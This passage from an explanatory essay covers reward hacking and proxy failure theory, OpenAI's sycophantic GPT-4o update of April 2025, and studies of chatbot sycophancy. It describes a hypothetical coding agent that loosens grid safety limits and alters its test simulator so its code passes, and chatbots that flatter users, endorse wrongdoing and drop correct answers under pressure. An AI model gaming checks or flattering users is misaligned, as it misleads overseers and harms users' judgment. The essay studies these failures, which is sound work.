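Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If every random policy is available, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as true value does or give them all the same score, unless true value is the same for every policy. Language models are random policies, since they normally draw each word from a set of probabilities. But *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of the theorem for a finite set of policies, in which a useful unhackable proxy exists under a mild condition.

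The standard is so strict that a proxy counts as hackable even if the loss is tiny or training would never find the policy that causes it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan consider it clearly too restrictive in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). Skalse and colleagues call their own definition conservative, and also cite experiments in which Alexander Pan and others deliberately built flawed proxies for nine settings and found that optimization led to reward hacking in five. The theorem shows that almost any proxy can fail, but not how often this will happen.

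### Why capability matters

A weak optimizer may never find a proxy's worst flaws. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies what happens as the optimizer becomes more capable. It considers goals that depend only on outcomes and that designers finalize before the AI learns about its surroundings.

Marklund and colleagues compare two robots that know nothing about what people want. One is untrained, so it falls over and lies on the floor. The other is superintelligent and pursues a random goal. It would rearrange the world to suit that goal, and few such arrangements would be fit for people to live in. They define a catastrophe as a result below a safety threshold that lies between these two outcomes.

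They then calculate how much information about human preferences a goal must contain to keep a highly capable AI above the threshold. In simplified form:

information needed ≥ D / p

Here p is the chance that a capable AI could bring about any particular outcome if it tried, and D measures how much better the designers want the result to be than the result of a random goal.

Suppose all possible outcomes are sorted into a billion groups, and only the outcomes in one group will turn out to be achievable. The designers don't know which group when they fix the goal, but the AI finds out and brings about the achievable outcome its goal ranks highest. The designers therefore have to consider the top-ranked outcome in every group. If one outcome in a hundred is safe and they want a safe result at least half the time, they need at least 2.3 bits of information per group, or 2.3 billion bits in all.

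That is about 290 megabytes, which is well within reach. Marklund and colleagues get far larger requirements because they suppose that specifying one safe outcome, such as everything that will happen to a company's software, might take terabytes, and that the designers might need to specify millions or billions of such outcomes. How alarming the result is depends heavily on these guesses.

The proof also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. Human preferences are much more regular. Someone who knows that people need oxygen can reject an enormous number of futures at once. In another version of the theorem, similar outcomes have the same value. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be achievable or unachievable together. But if the groups of similar outcomes are broad, an AI could nearly always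 reach at least one outcome in each, and the requirement would be much smaller. However, outcomes in a broad group may look alike and still differ greatly in value.

In their example, an electricity company rewards a coding agent for reducing power cuts and passing simulated safety tests. Most of the power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so its code still passes. The power stays on, as the company wanted, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout has gone up. An incompetent agent couldn't have done this. The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but they couldn't list every possible trick in advance.

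Limited capability can make even a poor goal useful. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any amount of information, however small, there is some goal and some level of optimization pressure that does better on average than acting without any knowledge, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law". They limit the pressure with a penalty on KL divergence, much as developers do in preference training. But the proof doesn't establish what the right level is.

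It also doesn't settle what a chatbot will do after training. Developers usually release a model with fixed parameters, which isn't explicitly maximizing a reward when it answers a question. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether it might still behave as if it were.

Their later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), measures harm against what would have happened if nobody had deployed the AI. On this definition, a robot that knocks over a vase does harm, but it causes a catastrophe only if it undoes much of what is good about the present world. There is good reason to expect Actual Balance to hold for the world as a whole, because people have spent a long time improving their surroundings and evolved to need things the Earth already had, such as oxygen. An optimizer that neglects most of what people value could therefore do a great deal of damage.

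### One mechanism for rats, brains and peacocks

In 1902, French officials in Hanoi paid residents for rat tails to reduce the number of rats. People soon began breeding rats for their tails. John and colleagues argue that brains, institutions and animal signals can all go wrong in much the same way. A regulator (the officials) has a goal (fewer rats) and rewards or selects agents (the residents) according to a proxy (tails).

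There is pressure toward proxy failure when the agents' success depends on the proxy and they can raise it without serving the goal, even if nobody cheats on purpose. Dopamine, for example, helps the brain estimate which actions are worth pursuing. John and colleagues treat the brain's system for setting priorities as the regulator and the patterns of activity that represent possible actions as the agents. A drug that directly raises the dopamine signal strengthens the patterns that lead to taking it, whether or not it does the person any good. Similarly, when peahens choose mates by their plumage, showy males may leave more offspring even if they aren't healthier.

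Proxies under pressure don't always fail. Some signals are too closely tied to what they represent to fake. Other proxies inflate but stay informative, because when all scores rise together, the highest can still identify the best candidates. Consequences for the regulator can also limit failure. A peahen that chooses badly leaves fewer descendants, and a company that rewards the wrong work may go bankrupt. John and colleagues expect proxy failure to be worst where regulators face few such consequences, as in some public institutions.

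A commentary published with the article replies that rules of thumb are proxies too, but good ones don't get worse with use. People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples. Heavy news coverage can mislead them, but their memory has no separate goal that misleading them would serve. A hospital can likewise have its doctors choose a treatment for heart attacks by asking three yes-or-no questions. The doctors want the patients to live, so they have little reason to get around the rule. In Hanoi, by contrast, the officials wanted fewer rats and the residents wanted an income. On this view, aligning people's goals may work better than looking for a cleverer proxy.

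This is persuasive about people, since a girl who is fond of her little brother has less reason to fake kindness to him when her parents are watching. It is less persuasive about AI training, because the policies in the overoptimization experiments had no rival goal that led them to deceive the reward model, yet training still found bad answers with high scores. Good rules of thumb may last mainly because nothing is searching for their weaknesses. When advertisers start searching, a rule such as trusting a familiar name becomes less reliable.

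Other commentators doubt that proxies simply fail or succeed. Pernu (2024), in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, argues that whether a proxy has failed depends on how broadly one views the system, much as kindness to strangers can count as a misfire or a success. José-Miguel Fernández-Dols thinks that most proxies are impossible translations of abstract goals into concrete measures, and that they "succeed" as long as a society is willing to keep up the illusion. His objection is serious for models that assign a number to everything of value, but less so for Actual Balance, which requires only that people can recognize some states as worse than the present.

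### How well the assumptions fit people and AI

Imagine a surgeon who badly wants her colleagues to admire her. Her time is limited, so an extra evening at the hospital is an evening away from her children, just as the models assume. But she also gets tired and misses them. Because she has these other drives, what she finds rewarding includes, at least partly, most of the things that matter to her. The proxy isn't fixed either. Her colleagues will stop admiring her if they discover that she hides her mistakes, and her family may judge her by different standards. She will also try only a few of the many ways to win admiration.

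Full optimization of a fixed proxy is therefore a poor description of most lives. It fits addiction better, because a drug can raise the brain's signal directly while other rewards lose their appeal. It may also fit a dictator whose courtiers are afraid to show disapproval, since nobody corrects the proxy and he has the means to keep pursuing it.

AI training fits these theoretical models better in some ways. The reward model usually stays fixed during a round of training, and the policy can try an enormous number of answers. Probability is also a strictly limited resource, because the probabilities of all possible answers to a question must add up to one. Making a flattering answer more likely therefore makes other answers less likely.

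But a reward model scores the whole answer and is trained on the preferences of people who care about accuracy as well as charm. It is more likely to give accuracy too little weight, or to reward confidence in its place, than to ignore it completely. The proof that omitted features fall to their minimum values doesn't cover that case. Accuracy and charm also conflict mainly when the truth is unwelcome, and an answer about the boiling point of water can easily have both. Finally, developers can limit the policy's drift or stop training early, whereas the proof concerns a process that runs to the end.

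The starting point is more concerning, because preference training usually begins with a model that already gives many good answers. Training can therefore make its answers worse, as the legal model's fall in accuracy showed.

How bad the worst outcome can be depends on what people let the system do. A chatbot that only comments on poems does little damage with one flattering answer, but an agent that controls an electricity grid can do far more, even if both learned from equally flawed proxies. Neth points out that the harm grows when an AI system operates on a planetary scale, and he expects the optimization pressure on AI to increase.

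## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An overly flattering version of GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for only about four days. But it is one of the best-documented cases of sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or praise users more than it should, because OpenAI later explained how it had trained and tested the model.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced that it improved "both intelligence and personality". Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) recounts that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". In a more worrying case, according to *The User Is Always… a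 Genius!*, someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations in praise of hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to make the replies less flattering by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday, 28 April, it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, a process that took about 24 hours. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a much longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. In the first, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

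### How approval could outweigh the other rewards

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written principles, and whether users like it. The weight on each signal affects which answers become more likely.

The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also included newer data and changes to how ChatGPT uses its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

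A made-up example shows how harmless changes can combine badly. Someone asks for an opinion of a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, because some users dislike criticism. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward is the sum of each score multiplied by its weight.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on thumbs | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
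|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The honest answer still scores higher if the developers only raise the weight on thumbs ratings or only lower the weight on the main signal. If they do both, the flattering answer scores 0.01 higher, and even that small a difference can change behaviour a lot over thousands of rounds of training. OpenAI did not publish the weights it used, and its update changed more than the weights.

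Users also tend to rate advice right after reading it, before they have acted on it and seen the result. A woman who is told that her café will be a triumph may click thumbs-up tonight and lose her savings next year, but she won't go back to change the rating. OpenAI found thumbs-down clicks useful because they usually mean that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is more ambiguous, since people may click it because an answer was right or because it was nice to read. Praise may also be easy for a model to learn, because it can raise the score on almost any topic, whereas knowing tax law helps only with tax questions.

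In the laboratory experiments on overoptimization, researchers kept the reward model fixed and optimized harder against it, whereas OpenAI changed the reward itself. Less training would probably have produced less flattery, but the reward would still have favoured the wrong answers.

### What the tests showed

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. But none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, even though its principles discouraged sycophancy and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor, developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

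OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users try a new model and the company compares their clicks, preferences and usage with those of other users. Staff called the winning candidate HH. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH and said it felt off, because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. In OpenAI's milder account, some testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company gave more weight to favourable numbers than to these impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

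A small trial is also bad at detecting rare harm. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial of 10,000 people would include about seven such users, too few to affect the averages, and some of them might have clicked thumbs-up.

### What outsiders could check

Anyone with a ChatGPT account could see the flattery. Outsiders also compared the system prompts from before and after the incident, and MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* mentions a change in the prompt as a possible cause. OpenAI blamed the training instead, and later wrote in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that system prompts affect a model's output less than changes in training do.

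Nobody outside OpenAI could check the training explanation, because the reward weights, clicks and trial results are private. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the company's first account "relatively thin" but was much happier with the second, which reminded him of a good postmortem, the analysis that engineers write after a system fails. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for The New York Times, provide some support for the explanation. They report that teams examining HH found the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This evidence still comes from insiders, some of whom spoke with the company's approval.

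The interviews also give reason to doubt that the thumbs signal caused all of the flattery. OpenAI described the version it restored, which staff called GG, as more balanced. But GG dated from late March, and Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which includes GG. The company kept it because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. If the thumbs signal was new in the April update, it can't explain the flattery in GG. It may have made an existing tendency worse, and OpenAI wrote only that user feedback was "likely amplifying the shift". This is more cautious than Lambert's explanation, in which the thumbs signal overpowered the others.

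### Why users rewarded it and then rejected it

Users' approval helped produce the flattery, which came to light when users complained. Nobody has shown that the people who approved were the same people who complained, so we can't conclude that people liked the model reply by reply but rejected it on reflection. The trial involved a small number of users, while about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in 10,000 of them complained, there would be 50,000 complaints even if everybody else was content.

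Some people probably did change their minds, though. A thumbs-up is close to an instant reaction, the kind that flattery influenced most in Chan and Sengupta's experiments. Repetition also matters, because a user may believe ChatGPT the first time it calls a question brilliant, but by the tenth time, when the question is a simple one about cooking, the compliment is obviously worthless. People who rate replies one at a time are never asked about the repeated praise.

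Users could also see how ChatGPT flattered other people. Vonk observed that onlookers notice flattery between people more readily than its targets do. A man who had enjoyed hearing that his business plan was visionary might doubt the praise after reading about the soggy cereal café. He couldn't make that comparison in an A/B test, where he sees only his own conversations.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

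Some users still liked GPT-4o on reflection. When GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025, some said the new model was colder and that they had lost a friend. They organized on X under #Keep4o, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports that they valued GPT-4o's conversational tone and emotional responsiveness. OpenAI restored access to the model for paying subscribers.

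In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. That figure probably understates the model's appeal, since people on the free plan couldn't choose it. Protesters called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" in their *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026). Some users built their own copies, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

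Many of these people had months to think about what they wanted. Some may have grown attached to the flattery, much as people grow attached to companion chatbots. But they also told OpenAI that they needed GPT-4o for creative work and liked its warmth, and a warm reply can still be honest.

### Which judgment a trainer should use

In its first account of the update, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This is a sensible goal, but long-term satisfaction is hard to measure. The obvious measure is whether people come back, and HH did well on that. But a user may return every day because the advice works, or because ChatGPT praises his poems when nobody else does. Asking him a month later whether the advice was good would be a better measure, but if ChatGPT has convinced him that he is a great poet, his later judgment will be no more reliable than his first.

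An outside reader can judge the praise in a conversation more fairly than the user can, but is less able to judge whether a recipe suited the user. It would therefore make sense to use clicks mainly to find mistakes, and to have people whom the answer doesn't flatter judge its honesty. OpenAI's expert testers were roughly in that position, and they were right about HH, but we can't tell from one success how often they object to a good model.

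Commercial pressure favours the quick signals. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI later said that feedback from users who wanted GPT-4o back had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personalities.

### Lawsuits over harm

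Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Case reports can't show how many of these crises would have happened without ChatGPT, and some of the families have gone to court over that question.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed misuse of ChatGPT, Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) coordinated the Raines' suit with eleven others. The petition alleges "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions", but the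 judge ruled only that the cases should be coordinated.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulates users to keep them engaged. The families' coordinated cases were still open on 1 December 2026, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

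The families' lawsuits might reveal little about the April update even if they succeed, because they concern GPT-4o more generally. Raine began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025, before the update. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes the case of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in August, more than three months after the rollback.

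### Testing since the rollback

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to give testers' impressions more weight. It also said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the metrics looked good. In August 2025, it published sycophancy test results alongside GPT-5.

| Model | Sycophancy on fixed prompts (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Most recent GPT-4o | 0.145 |
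| GPT-5, fast version | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, version that reasons before answering | 0.040 |

In early trials with real users, the fast version gave sycophantic replies 69 percent less often than GPT-4o did among free users and 75 percent less often among paying users.

These are large improvements, but OpenAI measured them itself, and it had also used a sycophancy score, which is another proxy, as a reward in training. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the results, welcomes the reduction in blatant flattery but warns that training against it may eventually produce flattery that users don't notice.

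Later models are harder to compare. The safety section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) has no sycophancy score. It covers mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, using simulated users who try to draw bad replies out of the model over long conversations. The larger of the two new models did about as well as its predecessor except on self-harm, where it did significantly worse. OpenAI released it, noting that trials with real users had shown no increase in bad replies, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. In April 2025 the company had also gone ahead after a live trial looked better than another test, but that trial measured what users liked rather than counting bad replies.

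## Sycophantic advice and the human judgments behind it

Researchers had documented the weakness behind GPT-4o's flattery about eighteen months before OpenAI released the April update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024), first published in October 2023, tested five chatbots, including Claude 2 and GPT-4. The chatbots tended to review an argument more favourably when the user claimed to like it. They also backed down easily. When users answered a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

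### What raters reward

To find out whether human raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from human comparisons that Anthropic had used in training. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more polite, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer raters chose. But the effect was small, as no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

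In another experiment, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, they generated 4,096 answers that agreed with the user and kept the one a reward model scored highest, so the falsehoods came with unusually persuasive arguments. Claude 2's reward model scored these answers above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the falsehood higher 45 percent of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

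The raters were judging replies to somebody else's misconception, so vanity can't explain the human result. They weren't allowed to look anything up, and a well-written falsehood sometimes convinced them. Judges therefore need to know the subject or have time to check the answer, even when it doesn't flatter them.

Optimizing against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Choosing the best of up to 32 answers made the model less likely to adopt users' wrong answers or repeat their mistakes. During reinforcement learning, however, biased feedback and repeated mistakes both increased. In another test, a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote thousands of replies to each of the hardest misconceptions. A perfect judge could have found a truthful reply among them for about three quarters of the misconceptions, but Claude 2's reward model picked one for only a quarter.

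### Advice about quarrels

These tests mostly concerned facts, but many people ask chatbots whether they have treated someone badly. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a chatbot affirms the user's actions or self-image. A chatbot can do this while disagreeing with the user's words, as when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and it replies "You did what's right for you".

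The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and measured how often they explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. One source of questions was the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was to blame. The researchers picked 2,000 posts in which the readers' verdict was that the writer was at fault.

| Material | People who endorsed the action | Models that did, on average |
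|---|---|---|
| 3,027 general requests for advice | 39% | 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers readers had judged wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements describing harmful, deceptive or illegal acts | No comparison | 47% |

In one case, a visitor to a park without bins left rubbish hanging from a tree. According to Fortune (2026), a popular human reply explained that people are expected to take their rubbish home from parks without bins. GPT-4o called the visitor's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*.

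The paper's main finding is that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans", and many news reports repeated this as a percentage. Lee (2026), in the Korean blog post *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, argues that it must mean percentage points, and the paper's numbers support this. People endorsed the action in 39 percent of general advice questions. A rate 49 percent higher would be about 58 percent, but even the least sycophantic model endorsed it in 77 percent, 38 points above the human rate. On the Reddit posts the human rate was zero, so a percentage increase can't be calculated. The 49 appears to be the average of three results: models were 48 points above people on general advice, 51 on the Reddit posts and 47 on the harmful acts. On general advice, models endorsed the user's action more than twice as often as people did.

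These rates leave out replies that took no explicit side. For general advice, a typical model took a side in about 885 of its 3,027 replies, so the 87 percent covers less than a third of them. The zero for the Reddit posts also comes from how the researchers chose them, since some readers of a post will have sided with its writer even when most didn't. But the Reddit result held up when the researchers compared the models' replies with paid volunteers' judgments instead.

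### What one conversation changed

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute taken from Reddit and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Everyone then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after endorsement than after criticism.

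| Experiment | Belief that one was right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone of reply varied (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, stated author varied (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Among those who had received criticism, 75 percent apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received endorsement.

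People nevertheless rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. Some called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only echoed their own view. The effect on their judgment was about the same whether the reply sounded friendly or mechanical, and whether they believed a person or an AI had written it. Labeling advice as AI-generated would therefore probably not protect people from this effect.

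Half a point on a seven-point scale is a modest change, and the researchers didn't check whether anybody later made up with the other person. They also had no neutral reply for comparison, because participants tended to read attempts at neutrality as mild approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologize than they would have been without advice. In the live chats, some participants may also have been in the right, in which case being less willing to apologize would do no harm. That objection doesn't apply to the imagined disputes, where Reddit's readers had judged the person wrong.

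### Warmth and mistakes

A friendlier tone didn't make endorsement more persuasive in these experiments, but training a chatbot to sound friendlier can change what it tells people. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had chatbot replies from real conversations rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the warmer replies, then compared each with its original version on questions with checkable answers.

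Warm models made more mistakes than the original models on every test. Their error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points, and the original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 percent. The gap between warm and original models was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. In the researchers' example, a user who is feeling down asks whether the Earth is flat and says they think it is. The original model corrects this, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees. The paper's abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, more than any of these averages for ordinary questions.

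Nearly all the warm models did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had not simply become less capable. The training procedure doesn't seem to be the cause either. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the cold replies may have differed from the warm ones in more than warmth, but the result is still good evidence that fine-tuning doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate.

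This training used no human ratings. Ibrahim and colleagues suspected from the start that warm language and a reluctance to contradict people go together in human writing, so a model that learns one may pick up the other. People often soften the truth for a friend who is upset. That can be kind when the friend asks about a haircut, but much less so when they ask whether a symptom needs a doctor.

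### From a rating to a quarrel

Suppose a man forgets his sister's birthday, tells her she is making a fuss, and asks a chatbot whether he was wrong. One reply advises him to call her and apologize. Another points out how busy he has been and suggests she could have been more understanding. He prefers the second, as people in Cheng's experiments generally did, and gives it a thumbs-up. If the developer trains on such ratings, the chatbot produces more replies like this one, which make other users less likely to apologize after a quarrel.

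Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training a chatbot to earn higher reward makes it more sycophantic. Under light training, the chatbot agrees with a user's false belief more often if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Heavier training gives more weight to the highest rewards, so a few exceptionally persuasive falsehoods can make the chatbot more sycophantic even when corrections earn more on average.

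Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in the chatbot. Suppose all agreeing answers score the same amount, *d*, above all corrections. Training with the usual penalty on drift from the original model then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(*d*/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If raters choose an agreeing answer over an otherwise equal one 56 percent of the time, which is about the largest effect Sharma and colleagues found for any feature, *d* is 0.24. A model that starts by agreeing with a false belief 20 percent of the time will then end up agreeing 24 percent of the time if λ is 1, 40 percent if λ is 0.25, and 74 percent if λ is 0.1.

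The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If it had agreed only once in a thousand times, the same training with λ at 0.1 would raise this to about 1 percent. Optimization needs some sycophantic answers to amplify, and a model that has high confidence in the correct answer rarely produces them. Real raters also reward truthfulness, which can cancel or reverse the advantage of agreement. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favoured agreement, and that this changed the models' behaviour in every set-up they tried.

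Cheng and colleagues think training has probably already shifted chatbots in this direction, but no study has traced how one user's ratings affect, through training, the advice another user gets about a quarrel. Their participants' ratings weren't used for training, and most companies don't publish the ratings they train on. The closest documented case is GPT-4o's April 2025 update.

The user is also both rater and learner in this loop. He rates when he clicks thumbs-up, and he learns when the chatbot's approval affects how he treats his sister. Ordinarily, wanting approval would help mend their quarrel, because his sister will think better of him if he calls to apologize. The chatbot lets him feel good about himself without calling, so his sister, who never used it, doesn't get her apology. The earlier experiments on flattery mostly showed people misjudging a shop, a computer or their own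 work, but here exploiting the desire for approval makes people less kind to someone else.

It may do so partly by turning attention away from that person. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. If Byrnes is right that sympathy depends on what someone is thinking about, a reply that keeps the user's attention on himself would weaken his sympathy for the other person, even if his capacity for it were unchanged.

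### How much comes from preference training

Preference training may get too much of the blame for sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, which suggested that imitating human text and example answers had contributed. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. The models were trained first to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and then on preferences between answers. Two of them had further training on tasks with checkable answers.

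Yang and colleagues used three tests. The first counts how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user argues against it. The second counts how often it sides with the user's opinion on philosophy, politics or language research, where 50 percent would be neutral. The third, from *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), covers validation, evasive advice and acceptance of the user's assumptions. The scores below are averages across the three models.

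| Test | After text prediction | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Social sycophancy | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Nearly all of the final sycophancy was in place before preference training, which raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. The largest late increase, 11.7 points on opinions in one model, came from the training stage that used checkable answers. Using a measure based on the models' internal activity, Yang and colleagues also found that the preferred answers in the preference data were slightly more sycophantic than the rejected ones. The raters therefore did favor sycophancy, but these models had seen far more of it in the example answers.

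This weakens the simple account in which human ratings create sycophancy in a model that had none. Preference training may still have contributed, because many of the example answers were written by other AI models that had been through it. A small model may therefore have copied habits that human ratings had produced in a larger one. All three models were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and none was a popular commercial chatbot.

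*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions of open models and found that different kinds of sycophancy begin at different stages of training. Even models that had only learned to predict text were more likely to choose a wrong answer when the question included a claim that this answer was right, especially if the claim came from a professor. But these models mostly kept their answer when a user simply objected to it, while every version with later training changed its answer more often.

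That seems to conflict with the first row of the table, where text prediction alone produced the highest rate of surrender, but the tests differ. Yang and colleagues' simulated user offered increasingly elaborate arguments and citations, whereas the plain objection in Yao and colleagues' test gave no reason. A model may change its answer in response to an argument without having learned to back down whenever someone is displeased.

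If some sycophancy comes from imitation, human social drives may influence training in two ways. Raters sometimes reward an answer because it is agreeable, and models imitate text written by people who often wanted their readers to like them. Changing how companies collect ratings would affect only the first.

### What current tests measure

Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, point out that researchers use the word for behaviours as different as agreeing with a false claim, praising the user too much and withholding criticism. A remedy for one may not work for another. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found evidence inside the models that such behaviours are separate. They compared a model's internal activity when it praised the user with its activity when it didn't, and treated the average difference as a signal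 for praise. They found signals for agreement in the same way. Strengthening the signal for agreement with false claims made the model agree with wrong sums more often, but hardly changed how much it praised people. Strengthening the signal for praise made the model praise people more, but hardly changed how often it agreed with wrong sums.

They also found different signals for agreeing with a user who is right and agreeing with one who is wrong, even though the replies can look the same. A developer could therefore, in principle, suppress false agreement without making the model argue with everyone. But the separation also means a chatbot could stop calling its users brilliant and still tell them they were right about a quarrel. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of what users have made or done, so it often does separate harm without any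 change of opinion.

Some measures probably overstate the problem. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) rewrote human replies to Reddit disputes to be more receptive, for example by acknowledging the other point of view, without changing their conclusions. Their scores for social sycophancy still rose. "I can see why you were angry, but you owe her an apology" is good advice, and a test that penalizes its first half will favour bluntness. Other tests may understate the problem. *SyPS* (2026) warns that a single neutral prompt may miss how a model behaves when users are distressed or ask for reassurance.

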